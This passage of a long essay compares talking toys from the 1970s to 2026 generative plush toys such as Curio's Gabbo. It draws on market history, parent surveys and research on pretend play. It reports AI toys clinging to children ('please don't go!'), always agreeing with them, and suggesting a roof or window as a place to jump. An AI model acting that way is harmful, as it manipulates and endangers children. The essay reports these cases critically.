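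Xiao and colleagues built classroom software that let children aged seven to nine write some of these instructions. Children described their toy's job, personality and limits in their own words, and the software added the descriptions to the text that guided each reply. They could also adjust settings for qualities such as formality and assertiveness. In Curio's app, parents can add their own prompt, for instance to make the toy talk more about dinosaurs. Making the same change to Hello Barbie would have required writing and recording new lines.

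Makers can put safety rules in the same instructions, train the model to avoid certain subjects, or have a second program check each reply before the toy speaks it. Curio describes its model as built specifically for its toys, with guardrails for children. Sim, in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*, attributes Gabbo's chatbot to OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if Curio has adapted an OpenAI model.

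AI toys sometimes break character because of the rules they run under. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you," it answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided," according to the University of Cambridge. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes Miiloo toys that run on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, they call the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful." The toymaker may have written a rule about this, or the reaction may have come with the model, but the child hears it as the toy's opinion in either case.

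The American nonprofit Common Sense Media tested three generative toys, Curio's Grem, Bondu and the robot Miko 3, and rated 27 percent of their replies inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). The testers deliberately asked about sensitive subjects, so inappropriate replies would probably be less common in ordinary family use. In the organization's poll, only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, though a third weren't sure whether there had been one.

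A language model does not store past conversations on its own. For a toy to refer to what a child said last week, its software has to save the conversation, or notes on it, and add them to the model's input. These records can include anything a child has said, whereas Hello Barbie kept only the answers its writers had flagged. Curio deletes transcripts from its servers after 90 days, so if a child mentions in September a game she played in May, Gabbo may have no record of it unless the company stores its notes on her separately.

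### Delay, mishearing and mistaken speakers

Hello Barbie's button was awkward, but it signaled exactly when a child had finished speaking. A toy without one has to judge from silence, and small children often stop mid-sentence to think. Waiting for a full second of silence delays every reply by at least a second, while a shorter wait means interrupting the child more often. After the wait, the software still has to finish recognizing the child's words, write at least the start of an answer and turn it into sound. Curio says the process is fast enough to keep the rhythm of a normal conversation, but gives no figure.

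Open listening also makes it harder to tell who is speaking. The person pressing Barbie's buckle was usually the person talking, but Gabbo's microphone picks up parents as well as the child. Unless the software can separate the voices, the model receives their words as though one person had said them. The Cambridge researchers saw Gabbo mistake parents' voices for the child's and ignore some interruptions. A toy may miss an interruption because its designers stop it from listening while it speaks, so that it doesn't respond to its own voice.

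Mishearing a child is more harmful when the toy's reply is fluent. Julie told a child not to mumble, which was rude but made the problem obvious. A generative toy can give a sensible answer to something the child never said. When Gabbo misheard a three-year-old's "I'm sad," it cheerfully suggested keeping the fun going. The mistake can also affect later replies, because the misheard words stay in the conversation that the model uses to generate them.

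### "Are you hungry?"

Suppose a child asks the same question of Julie, Hello Barbie and a generative toy.

| | Julie, 1987 | Hello Barbie, 2015 | A generative toy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the child does | Speaks in the voice the doll has learned | Holds the buckle, waits for the tone, speaks and lets go | Speaks, once the toy is on |
| What the software works with | The sound of a stored word, perhaps "hungry" | Words that match an entry in the script | The whole sentence, along with the conversation so far |
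| Reply | "Not at the moment, thanks" | "I could eat a whole pizza! What's your favorite topping?" (illustrative) | "My tummy is rumbling like a volcano! What's cooking?" (illustrative) |
| Reply if the speech is unclear | "Don't mumble" | "Really? No way!" | "No, I'm not angry! Are you?" (illustrative) |

The Press printed both of Julie's replies in 1987 and gave "I'd like something for my tummy" as another answer to the question. "Really? No way!" was a real Barbie line, but it is used here as an illustration. The writers meant it for moments when a child had just told Barbie something, so it would have been an odd reply to a question.

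The toys differ more in how they respond to the child's answer. If the child tells Barbie that her favorite topping is pineapple, and the writers have listed pineapple as a possible answer, Barbie plays a line about it. If they have also flagged the question, Barbie can mention pineapple the next week. If the child says "worms," Barbie will probably reply, "Really? No way!" A generative toy can go along with the answer and ask whether worms are better in a soup or a cake. It is a more flexible partner than Barbie because it can use ideas that no writer expected. But a child playing with a silent bear also has to decide whether the bear likes worms, and the generative toy's reply removes that decision.

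The question may also be part of a game. Gabbo can hear but not see, so if the child fills an acorn cap with imaginary soup and asks whether Gabbo is hungry, it will answer without knowing about the soup. If she said a minute ago that she was making acorn soup, the model can ask for a bowl, but it may instead explain that toys don't eat. According to Spichak, when a child told Gabbo that it was time to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep.

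### Easier conversation, difficult listening

Much of what seems new in generative toys existed in a narrower form before. Julie could bring up a subject, and Hello Barbie could bring up one based on what a child had said the week before. A generative toy can start from any remark in its saved conversations, and it can keep going when the child takes the conversation in an unexpected direction. Curio's toys also have set activities, such as songs and a game of 21 questions. A parent can start or stop these from a phone app, possibly while in another room.

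Recognizing children's speech has remained difficult. Reddy explained in 2015 that children have higher voices than adults, stutter and repeat themselves, and use different words. Engineers had trained systems such as Apple's Siri on adult speech, so ToyTalk gathered tens of millions of children's utterances, partly through its own games and apps. Curio now says its software understands children better than a typical chatbot.

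The toys still failed often in recent tests. When Dangol and colleagues gave three Curio toys to eight children aged six to eleven in October 2025, the conversations frequently broke down. Common Sense Media found that the toys it tested missed things people said, switched on at the wrong moments and struggled with different ways of speaking. Its own researchers ran those tests, so children's pronunciation can't be the whole explanation. Younger users probably make the problem worse. Mattel advised against Hello Barbie for children under six, while Curio's toys are meant for children as young as three, whose speech is less clear.

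A toy that relies on a server for its speech can also talk only as long as the service runs. Mattel reserved the right to end Hello Barbie's app service after October 15, 2018, less than three years after the doll's release, and Fairplay now lists the doll as discontinued. Curio says its toys would be regular plush without Wi-Fi, so a child whose Gabbo stopped talking for good could still play with it and make up its voice.

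### What is on sale, and how much of it sells

Curio's 2026 range has eight plush characters, including Gabbo, Grem, Poppy and Lingo. Gabbo cost £80 in Britain in March, according to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026). Hello Barbie went on sale at $74.99, and the Dino's list price was $119.99. Other generative toys include Bondu, Chatty Bear, FoloToy's plush animals and Haivivi's BubblePal. Common Sense Media found that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month and charge for more, so a low price can be misleading. Curio advertises that its toys need no subscription.

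Sales figures are uncertain. In June 2026, Spichak gave an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational, without naming its source. The estimate covers any toy with built-in AI, so the number of generative toys is probably smaller. Even so, it suggests a much larger business than when the Dino came out. The 74, an education news site, reported that Elemental Path sold more than $2 million worth of the toy in its first few months in 2016. At the list price, $2 million is about 17,000 dinosaurs.

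Forecasts for this market have long been ambitious. The American Library Association's *Connected Toys* cites a Juniper Research forecast that annual sales of internet-connected toys would grow from $2.8 billion in 2015 to $11.3 billion by 2020, or about 32 percent a year.

*U.S. Toy Sales Climb 20% Through September 2026, Circana Reports* (Hill, 2026) attributes a 20 percent rise in American toy sales in the first nine months of 2026 to collectibles, trading cards, licensed products and adult buyers. These newest figures cover toys of every kind, so the increase is not evidence of a boom in talking toys. Squishies, soft toys that do nothing except regain their shape after a squeeze, also sold well.

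## What toy makers and technologists promised, and what became of it

The arguments for buying smart toys have changed far less than the toys themselves. Since the 1970s, toy makers and engineers have argued that responsive toys can teach children at their own pace, answer their questions and keep them company. Some also say the toys will prepare children for a world full of computers.

### The case for a toy that responds

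Unlike an alphabet block, Speak & Spell could tell a child that she had misspelled "extra." A parent could too, but parents get tired and have dinner to cook, while the toy let her practice for as long as she kept pressing buttons. It had word lists at four levels of difficulty, according to Skow.

The promise to answer any question is newer, because the toy first has to recognize what the child has asked. *From Tamagotchi to Gabbo*, a history of interactive toys on Curio's website, says that with a language model no question is "too tough or too niche."

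Toy makers were promising companionship well before generative AI. In 1987 Gibbs described Dozzzy, a $60 doll from Lewis Galoob, as a toy for children whose parents rarely got home in time for bedtime stories. It asked about the child's day, yawned, and checked that she had brushed her teeth. Dozzzy was a poor substitute for a father reading aloud, but some of those children may otherwise have had nobody, and optimists can fairly compare the doll with that.

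They can also point to children who have little else to do. Julie Grassfield, who worked with young patients at a hospital in Dallas, used a toy that said "apple" when a child pressed a picture of one. She told The Christian Science Monitor in 1999 that it helped with language, coordination and self-esteem (*Toys of the future spark yearning for the past*). This was her professional impression, without a comparison group, but a child stuck in a hospital bed might well enjoy making something happen.

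### Teaching machines, 1979 and 1980

J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, told Time in 1979 that schoolteachers in the next decade would see "a new kind of animal walking through their doors." His company produced more of the chips in electronic toys than any other, so he had a commercial interest in the prediction. He did not say how these children would differ, which makes the prediction hard to check. Skow quoted him to support a broader claim that computer toys were teaching their owners a new kind of thinking and a strange new way of socializing. Skow wrote that playing with a machine was solitary but did not seem so.

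Texas Instruments kept a more modest promise with Speak & Spell, a $64.95 toy that spoke clearly enough to drill a child in spelling. A year after its release, the company could not make chips fast enough to meet demand, but strong sales don't measure how well the toy's owners learned to spell.

Bernie De Koven, a game designer at Ideal Toys, suggested an experiment to Skow. Give a group of children thirty beautiful mechanical games and two "cruddy" electronic ones, he said, and see what happens. He clearly expected the children to grab the electronic ones. They might have, but an hour with two new gadgets would have measured mainly the novelty effect. De Koven was also uneasy about what he was selling. He imagined a child with an electronic game thinking, "I don't need anybody, I got my game."

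Skow reported that hand-held computer toys had sold $35 million to $40 million in 1977, their first year. Skow expected sales to be ten times as high in 1979, which would have been about 7 percent of all American toy sales.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Electronic toys lose some Christmas glitter*, published in December 1980, gives a slower rate of growth. It reports that the number of electronic games given at Christmas doubled in 1978 and again in 1979, a fourfold rise. Both accounts could be right if the average price also rose about two and a half times. Skow did find buyers paying $40 to $50 in an industry that had considered $15 to $20 normal.

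In 1980 market growth slowed to between 15 and 50 percent, depending on the analyst, which was much less than manufacturers had expected. Randy Barton, the president of Parker Brothers, said "a lot of people are going to get burned." He said there were now some 300 electronic games for sale, up from around 100 the year before. Even with 50 percent growth, the average game would have sold half as well as in 1979.

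Adults had driven much of the boom, so its end did not necessarily mean that children had grown bored. Skow saw more adults than children in stores' electronic games departments, and many of the adults were buying for themselves. Doug Thomson, the president of the toy manufacturers' association, told The Christian Science Monitor that affluent shoppers had bought the games partly for prestige, which faded once everyone was used to a game with a memory. Children in the shops still ran to the electronic games first, but their parents steered them toward something cheaper.

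### Worlds of Wonder and the little girl's best friend

At the New York toy fair in February 1987, a reporter asked Don Kingsborough, the head of Worlds of Wonder, whether toys like the company's Teddy Ruxpin bear dampened imagination. Kingsborough replied that as children interact more with toys, "they actually enhance your imagination," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A brave new world of toys*. He explained, "Teddy will tell a story, then the child will tell a story."

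This argument is plausible because children borrow from the stories they hear, and a child who has just listened to the bear has a character and a setting to borrow. On Kingsborough's account, the toy tells the first story and the child tells the next, so nothing is lost. He offered no evidence that children did tell stories after the tape stopped, but researchers could have tested this by listening to them. Kingsborough also thought that an adult could more easily find out what was on a child's mind while they played with a toy together. Used this way, the bear would help parents and children talk, which is much less worrying than replacing the parent.

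At the same fair, a demonstrator introduced Julie, the doll that had to learn its owner's voice. She said that once the doll was trained, it and the child would be "able to engage in intelligent conversation." The company later called Julie the most sophisticated toy ever introduced in America and "still a little girl's best friend." Julie could recognize ten words, which was not enough for intelligent conversation, and a botched demonstration that autumn made this clear to the shareholders. Generative toys can now sometimes hold the sort of conversation the demonstrator described.

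Worlds of Wonder, founded in 1985, grew extremely fast. Gibbs reported that it earned $18.6 million on sales of $327 million in one fiscal year, then had a loss of $43 million by the third quarter of 1987. Its share price fell from $29 in June 1986 to just over $2 in November 1987. Three lenders had sued over unpaid bills, and the company's officers were meeting creditors as the Christmas season began.

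Julie can't have caused much of the losses, since they came before most children could have received the doll. Analysts told Gibbs that the company had expanded too quickly and spent too much just as toy sales slowed. Teddy Ruxpin's success had also attracted many imitators, which filled shops with talking toys. Mattel and Coleco had bad results that year too, and the October stock market crash made it a bad time to sell a $125 doll. Meanwhile, sales of the Etch A Sketch, a drawing toy with two knobs and no electronics, were up 50 percent.

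The collapse of Worlds of Wonder is therefore poor evidence about play. The company misjudged how many expensive toys parents would buy, but that doesn't tell us how the girls who owned a Julie used it. Some may have talked to the doll for a year, and others may have put it in a closet by New Year's Day. Commercial success is just as hard to interpret. Bandai sold close to 10 million Tamagotchis within a year of the launch in Japan, according to Curio, and the toy changed what its owners did all day. But in 1999 Daisuke Sekine, a ten-year-old in Tokyo whose father worked for a toy company, told The Christian Science Monitor that such toys were "sort of boring."

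### Preparing children for computers, 1999

Researchers from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had started a project called Toys of Tomorrow, visited that year's Tokyo Toy Fair. They brought a jacket that turned movement into music, toy cars that learned dance moves from one another, and a fluffy ladybug full of sensors. Michael Hawley, a professor at the lab, said, "It's not only important to put technology into toys, it's vital." He argued that the next generation would have this technology in its hands, so parents should start children on it in the playpen.

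His colleague Mitchel Resnick argued that a child can learn color, shape and size from blocks and finger paints, but "with computers, the possibilities are infinite." The psychologist John Cerio laughed at this and asked whether having only paints and blocks had limited Michelangelo or Einstein.

Both men overstated their case. Blocks also teach a child about balance. No toy on sale in 1999 offered infinite possibilities, and the Furby offered fewer than most. But Cerio overlooked what is special about a computer. A child can write an instruction, watch the machine carry it out exactly, and find out that it was not what she meant, which she can't do with paint.

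Lego's Mindstorms, a robot-building kit that went on sale in the late 1990s, is probably the best example of what Hawley and Resnick had in mind. A child wrote a program on the family computer and sent it by infrared to a Lego brick with a small processor inside. The kit won wide praise from people of all ages, and Curio's history treats it as the starting point for modern programmable robots. The child decides what the toy will do, which reverses the arrangement in Julie. Tom Jambor, a professor of early childhood education who doubted that smart toys could teach children to read a face or use humor, thought that "a really good toy is 90 percent kid and 10 percent toy." Mindstorms is much closer to that ratio than a talking doll is.

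Hawley was right that the next generation would grow up with computers everywhere. It is much less clear that they needed computers in their toys, since people who had played only with blocks presumably learned to use phones too. The wish behind his argument has lasted. In a 2021 survey described by Bangor University, many British parents wanted their children to understand new technologies, though 80 percent worried about who would have access to their child's data.

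Researchers also predicted in 1999 that stuffed animals would one day connect children to the internet, and Curio's now do. When asked whether he preferred smart toys or ordinary ones, Daisuke said he would much rather play outside.

### Mattel tries twice

In 2015 Mattel promised that its Hello Barbie doll could hold a conversation and remember it. Worlds of Wonder had also promised a doll that could converse, Julie, but Hello Barbie came closer to what was promised. It recognized far more than Julie's ten words and brought up things a girl had told it, though only in exchanges its writers had prepared.

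According to the Bangor account, Hello Barbie was short-lived, and security researchers soon found ways to hack it, which exposed home networks and children's recordings. Curio's staff think the doll fell short because ToyTalk was trying to build something like Siri or Alexa with a fraction of the money, so the voice would sometimes stutter or repeat itself. Curio sells a rival product and has an interest in this explanation. Neither account comes from Mattel or shows whether the girls who owned the doll had stopped talking to it.

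Toys that depend on a server can stop working when they fail commercially. The CogniToys Dino raised more than $275,000 on Kickstarter, according to Curio, but it could not answer many of the questions children asked. The company was small, and the computing needed to keep each dinosaur talking cost more every year. After a couple of years it shut down its servers, and the dinosaurs could no longer hold a conversation. The Julie doll also came from a failing company, but a girl who owned one could keep talking to it for as long as someone bought batteries. Makers who sell a toy as a friend seldom mention that it may stop talking if they can no longer afford to run it.

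Mattel's second attempt began in June 2025, when it announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Mattel promised to bring "the magic of AI" to its toys, with a first product to be announced that year. It spoke of a chance to "reimagine new forms of play," in words close to Resnick's hope of rethinking childhood. In Fortune's *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products* (2025), the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap described a more ordinary use, helping Mattel's designers explore ideas, and a child playing with a doll would not know that AI had helped to design it.

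Mattel ended the year without announcing its first AI product. "We don't have anything planned for the holiday season," a representative told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The company said the product would be for "older customers and families" because OpenAI's developer interface supports only users aged 13 and over. It also described AI as a complement to traditional play, a much more cautious aim than reimagining it.

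California state senator Padilla (2026) wrote to both companies in January to ask when the first product would come and whether any of their products would act as friends or companions. *It's Official* (Zahn, 2026) reports that Ynon Kreiz, who ran Mattel when it made the deal, left in October for a job at Paramount. *Mattel Q3 Sales Climb as Hot Wheels, KPop Demon Hunters Deliver* (Zahn, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter growth to toy cars and a cartoon about pop singers. No product from the partnership appears to have reached shops by December 2026.

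So the partnership cannot yet have changed how anyone plays. If Mattel keeps to its age limit, its first product will also reach children too late for most pretend play, which peaks at about age four. The company has sold a more modest AI toy, the board game Pictionary Vs. AI. In it, Google software tries to guess what the players have drawn, according to The Decoder.

### A remedy for screens

In 1987, a toy's connection to television was a selling point. Mattel's Captain Power jets exchanged signals with a television show, so a child could shoot at the villains on the screen and be shot at in return. The Christian Science Monitor's reporter wrote of toys that responded to television, "You can't get bigger than that." Today's makers advertise the lack of a screen. Bondu tells parents on its website to "say goodbye to screens," and Magical Toys sells a plush dinosaur as a screen-free companion.

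Screen-free play is the only really new promise, and a shrewd one, because a toy may compare better with a tablet than with an ordinary teddy bear. But owning a screen-free toy doesn't necessarily reduce the time a child spends looking at screens, since a family could easily end up with both the toy and a tablet.

Toy makers have returned to the old promises. In *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, Klein (2026) reports that Curio advertises Grem as a source of "endless conversation." She also describes a Senate hearing in January 2026 where Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that a Miko robot she had brought told children "I'm your best friend" and "please don't go!" Worlds of Wonder had made nearly the same claim about Julie to the adults who would buy the doll, whereas the Miko robot makes it directly to children.

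The promise to answer questions has come partly true. Unlike the Dino, a generative toy will respond to almost anything, though not always correctly. Testers from Common Sense Media got wrong answers about history and science from the toys they tried. When one tester, posing as a child, asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. A Curio spokesperson told Klein that the company puts parents' permission and control at the center of its products and accepts that AI for children carries "a heightened responsibility."

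Curio's *What Do Kids Actually Prefer?*, written in mid-2026, concedes that ordinary toys still dominate the market and that AI toys are a niche. Estimates of the niche's size in 2025 range from about $2 billion to $40 billion, so the analysts must have been counting different things. The clearest figures come from China, where sales nearly tripled in March 2025 and reached around 200,000 toys a month by May. If that pace held through December, as Curio says it did, sales for those eight months totaled about 1.6 million toys.

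Curio also admits that flashy toys rarely hold a child's attention for more than a few weeks. It thinks AI toys can avoid this because new software can give an old toy new abilities. That is plausible, though an update may only make the toy novel again for a while. Curio's staff also credit ordinary toys, writing that "they've had decades to perfect open-ended play."

The law may now affect American sales of AI toys as much as children's interest does. Belsky (2026), in *When a toy becomes a friend*, reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. ToyNews Online's blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) gives the start date as January 1 and reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two such toys after safety tests. If sales fall in 2027, it will again be hard to tell whether children had lost interest.

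### What parents want from AI toys

In the first week of December 2025, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged eight and under for Common Sense Media (margin of error 3.4 percentage points). *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) reports that 49 percent had bought an AI toy or were considering one, while 43 percent had none and did not intend to get one. SSRS also asked parents how important various benefits were.

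| What an AI toy might do | Parents who called it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Help the child learn | 70% |
| Encourage good behavior or manners | 62% |
| Help the child practice conversation or social skills | 51% |
| Take part in imaginative play | 40% |
| Keep an eye on the child when no parent is in the room | 37% |
| Give the child something to do alone | 35% |
| Provide companionship | 22% |

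Parents mostly want toys that teach, which is what Texas Instruments was selling in 1979. Companionship, which makers have promoted since at least the 1980s, came last. Fifty-six percent of parents did not want an AI toy to be their child's companion or sidekick, and 19 percent liked the idea at least somewhat. Robb and Mann found more interest among parents whose children used AI toys every day, 48 percent of whom had some interest in the idea, compared with 12 percent of those whose children never used them. A single survey can't show whether living with the toys made parents more interested or whether parents who already liked the idea were more likely to buy them.

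Some of the parents' wishes conflicted. More than a third wanted a toy that would watch over their child when they weren't there, which it could hardly do without recording or reporting what the child did. Yet 83 percent were at least moderately concerned about toys collecting personal information, and 42 percent wanted toys to save nothing.

Interest was highest among lower-income families. Of parents in households earning under $50,000 a year, 65 percent were planning to buy an AI toy or thinking about it, compared with 39 percent of those earning $100,000 or more. Black parents were about twice as likely as white parents to have bought or considered one (78 percent versus 36 percent). Poorer parents and Black and Hispanic parents also rated the benefits more highly. This fits the optimists' argument that such toys matter most to families with little access to tutors and few free evenings,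 though the parents may have had other reasons.

The ownership figures are hard to interpret because 27 percent of parents said their child used an AI toy at least once a week, but only 15 percent said they had bought one. Gifts and toys at daycare could explain part of the gap, and some parents may have counted gadgets that contain no AI. The figures also depend heavily on how pollsters define an AI toy. In a British poll from May 2026, half of children aged 16 and under had received an AI-powered toy or learning device, according to The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026), but the pollsters included smart tablets, a kind of screen that many AI toys are supposed to replace.

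American parents were unsure about the promise that AI toys would replace screen time. Robb and Mann found that 23 percent thought they were likely to use a toy this way, while 45 percent didn't know whether it would work. Among parents of daily users, 42 percent thought they were likely to. Far more parents, 63 percent, expected their child to spend less time on traditional play such as blocks, dolls, drawing and being outdoors, and 28 percent expected a large drop.

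## The objection that the toy does the child's imagining

Parents who expect AI toys to cut into their children's time with dolls and blocks share a worry that predates the microchip. In *Mythologies* (1957), the French critic Roland Barthes complained about toys without electronics. He wrote that most French toys were shrunken copies of adult things, such as Vespas, post offices, and dolls that drank from a bottle and wet their nappies. With such toys, a child could see himself only "as owner, as user, never as creator." The wetting doll's causes and effects were ready-made, and the girl only had to follow them. Barthes preferred plain blocks, because a child who builds something that walks or rolls "creates life, not property."

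He worried mainly about society, because he thought toy soldiers and toy postmen taught children to accept war and bureaucracy as natural. The essay doesn't describe any child playing, so it isn't evidence of what French girls did with the doll once they tired of its built-in functions. But later critics have applied his distinction between using a toy and creating with it to toys that talk.

### From wetting dolls to chatbots

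Some American toy makers of the period disagreed, believing that children benefited from toys that responded to them. David Moller reported in *Christmas and Freud* (1963) that nearly every toy company employed consulting psychologists, most of whom wanted give-and-take between child and toy. Louis Schlon, who advised the inventor Marvin Glass, thought the old Shirley Temple doll a poor toy because "it only took." He believed that a girl who hugged and kissed the unresponsive doll learned to accept her mother's affection in the same way. He said a child would learn to deal with people better "the more animation a toy has."

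This advice suited Glass, who had just invented Bibsy, a doll that dribbled soapy liquid for its owner to wipe up. But it ignored the child's part in imagining how a doll responds. A girl who kisses a silent doll can decide that it is shy, or that it would rather have its supper, and so practice both sides of the exchange. The most successful dolls that year, Barbie and her rival Tammy, did nothing on their own. One retailer gave Moller a more commercial reason for making toys animated, saying that they looked good on television.

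After a toy manufacturers' exhibit in New York, Time announced, "Make-believe is out, if not actually forbidden." The toys included puppets with eight or ten recorded lines and a bear that wandered around the room and bellowed in pain when a child hit it with blunted bullets. With a silent bear, the child has to decide whether he has hit it. The article probably dates from 1965. Its count of 92 days to Christmas implies September 24. Time then dated its issues on Fridays, and 1965 was the only year in the 1960s when September 24 was a Friday. The article could be a year or two older if the writer counted from another day of the week.

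Paul Valentine, who analyzed toys as products for Standard & Poor's, remarked in 1985 that children's teddies had been talking for decades without technology. He was explaining why he thought the mumbling A. G. Bear hadn't worked. He also told The Christian Science Monitor that electronic plush animals were one of the most exciting areas of the toy industry, so he wasn't making the critics' objection, though his remark sounds like it. A. G. Bear's maker had sold about 600,000 of the bears, though, and expected sales of $12 million to $15 million that year. The Teddy Ruxpin line, which left a child much less to imagine, was on course for $68 million. Its maker had spent three times as much on advertising and aimed much of it at parents, so the figures don't show which bear children preferred.

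Carlsson-Paige and Levin (1988), in *The Dangers of Interactive Toys*, objected to these toys on children's behalf and wanted them banned. By interactive toys they meant toy guns that exchanged signals with a television program, such as Mattel's Captain Power line. Their case began with simpler toys, the cartoon-based lines that manufacturers brought out after the Reagan administration deregulated children's television in 1984. They found that children's play was losing its "inventive, personalized quality" and coming to resemble the cartoons. Children playing cops and robbers had at least been able to explore violence in their own way, they argued, but interactive toys left a child able only "to aim, shoot, or change the channel."

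The article gives no figures for this change in play. Imagination was one of its three grounds for objection, along with the violence itself and the political ideas that a show about "Freedom Fighters" might give a child who could not yet tell the cartoon from the news.

By 2000 Diane Levin was criticizing a much wider range of toys. In Education Week's *Watchdog Group Questions Educational Value of Electronic Toys*, she objected to rattles, xylophones and stacking cups with microchips in them, although these toys involved no storytelling or shooting. "Kids come to think toys do things for them," she said. She expected children to carry this attitude into school, whereas those raised on blocks and dolls would try to work out arithmetic for themselves. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Where Did You Go, Raggedy Ann?* (2001) quotes Susan Recchia, a professor of education, who similarly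 thought children now expected stimulation "rather than thinking they will create the stimulation." The 1988 complaint had been about what children did while they held the toy, but Levin and Recchia were describing a habit that would continue after children stopped using it.

Other critics express the objection as a ratio. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, a psychologist at Temple University, said in TDmonthly's *Simple Toys Teach Best* (2007) that a toy teaches a young child most when it is "90 percent child and 10 percent toy." Tom Jambor had used almost the same words in 1999. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (November 2026) applied this rule to AI toys and found that they often break it. The percentages are a slogan rather than a measurement. A stick horse would presumably score well and Teddy Ruxpin badly, but it is unclear how to score a toy that speaks half the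 words in a conversation the child started.

Hirsh-Pasek's objections to AI toys now go well beyond the ratio. In a June 2026 interview with Temple University, she said that the toys often cannot make out what small children say, talk over them, and always agree with them. She asked what a child comes to expect when a toy says "I love you" 14 more times than a parent does. She compared the current products to junk food and said developers owed children something better, which implies that a good AI toy is possible.

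A 2026 essay on the news site Common Dreams rejects that possibility. It argues that dolls and stuffed animals are valuable because "their silence invites children to bring them to life," while a toy that controls half of every conversation leaves the child to react. Giving the toy more empathy, the essay argues, would make it more compelling and so more likely to replace other people. Susan Linn, a psychologist and ventriloquist who helped found the group now called Fairplay, defended the same kind of play long before any toy could compose a reply, in *The Case for Make Believe* (2008).

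### The argument in three premises

The critics differ in emphasis, but most of what they say about imagination fits one argument:

1. Children gain something by making up the pretense themselves.
2. A toy that supplies the voice and the story leaves them making up less of it.
3. Nothing else in the child's life makes up for the loss.

If all three premises are true, the toy leaves the child worse off. The critics argue mainly for the second and largely assume the other two.

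The benefit of pretending could simply be the pleasure children take in it. Barthes complained of toys that offered actions "without adventure, without wonder, without joy," and no developmental study is needed to show that a child growling for a toy bear is enjoying it. But most of his successors have also claimed that play has other effects on children, which researchers can test. Carlsson-Paige and Levin wrote that real play lays the foundation for conceptual growth, Levin wrote that it makes active learners, and the Common Dreams essay said that it helps children cope with the challenges of being human.

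### Whether pretending does children good

In 2013 Angeline Lillard and five colleagues published *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, a review of studies on whether pretend play helps children develop. They compared three possibilities. Pretend play might be crucial, so that children would develop less well without it. It might be one of several routes to the same abilities, which they called equifinality. Or it might be an epiphenomenon, a by-product of whatever really helps the child, such as an attentive parent who encourages pretending and also talks to the child a lot. The evidence differed from one ability to another.

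| Ability | What Lillard and colleagues concluded in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Language, storytelling and control of emotions | All three possibilities remain open |
| Social skills and executive function (planning, resisting impulses, holding things in mind) | The evidence leans against a crucial role |
| Reasoning | Pretending is not crucial, since other routes work too |
| Problem solving | No compelling evidence that pretending helps |
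| Creativity, intelligence and understanding other minds | Results conflict, and some good studies point to a by-product |

The result for creativity is the most awkward for critics of smart toys, since creativity is what they most often say the toys threaten. Some experiments had found that a session of play made children more creative, but the effect did not reappear when the tester did not know which children had played. Lillard and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims for the unique importance of pretend play. They did not conclude that pretending is useless, and many of the studies were too weak to settle the matter.

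Several psychologists replied in the same journal. In one reply, Hirsh-Pasek, Deena Weisberg and Roberta Golinkoff welcomed the call for better research but objected to dismissing studies one at a time when so many, using different methods, had found benefits from play. Their objection is reasonable if the studies have different flaws, but combining them does not help if they share a flaw, such as testers who know which children played.

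In their reply, Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik proposed that pretending exercises counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would follow if things were different. A child who decides that the bear is ill has to work out that it now needs a bed and a doctor. In *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play*, Francis and Gibson (2023) found a correlation of .51 between measures of pretend play and counterfactual reasoning in 189 children with an average age of 4.8 years. Differences in one could therefore account for about a quarter of the differences in the other. The correlation is substantial, but it could arise because some children are good at both, even if pretending doesn't improve reasoning.

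*The Effects of Fantastical Pretend-Play on the Development of Executive Functions* (2016) provides stronger evidence because it reports an experiment. Rachel Thibodeau and colleagues randomly assigned 110 children aged three to five to daily sessions of fantastical pretend play, sessions of play without pretending, or neither. After five weeks, only the children who had pretended showed gains in executive function, and the most engaged of them gained most. This supports the critics' first premise. However, engagement was not randomly assigned, so the most engaged children may have been ones who would have improved anyway.

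Researchers still disagree about whether pretend play contributes to children's development. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* (2023) lists theories in which pretending builds creativity, self-control or an understanding of other people, and others, such as Piaget's, in which it only reveals an ability the child already has. *The significance of parental mentalizing for four-year-old children's solitary pretend play* (2024) calls the evidence for a unique function inconclusive. It also cites many studies in which depression, trauma, hunger or poor care were associated with less playfulness. Children who are doing well may therefore be freer to pretend, which could partly explain why children who pretend a lot do well. By contrast, *Non-therapeutic play to overcome negative emotional symptoms and improve emotional intelligence* (2025), a systematic review, reports that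 psychologists in Vygotsky's tradition regard pretend play as the most important influence on development in the preschool years.

The strength of the case against smart toys depends on which of Lillard's three possibilities is true. If pretending is crucial to development, the case is strong. If it is one of several routes to the same benefits, a child gains from it but could make up for a lost hour by telling stories with her grandfather or arguing with her sister about the rules of a game. If it is a by-product of good care, she loses only some fun when the toy does the pretending, and the serious danger is that the toy will replace the adult who was looking after her.

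### A fixed story and a composed reply

Experiments comparing toys that do more with toys that do less can partly test the second premise, that a toy's contributions reduce the child's. But whether the premise holds also depends on what the toy supplies. Teddy Ruxpin and a generative toy can each supply the voice, the character, the story and the next move, yet they leave the child with very different roles.

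| | Teddy Ruxpin, while the tape runs | A generative toy, during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The bear does all the talking | The toy and the child take turns |
| Character | The writers have fixed it | The maker's instructions set it, and it can adapt to the child |
| Story | It is the same whatever the child does | Either of them can start it, change it or drop it |
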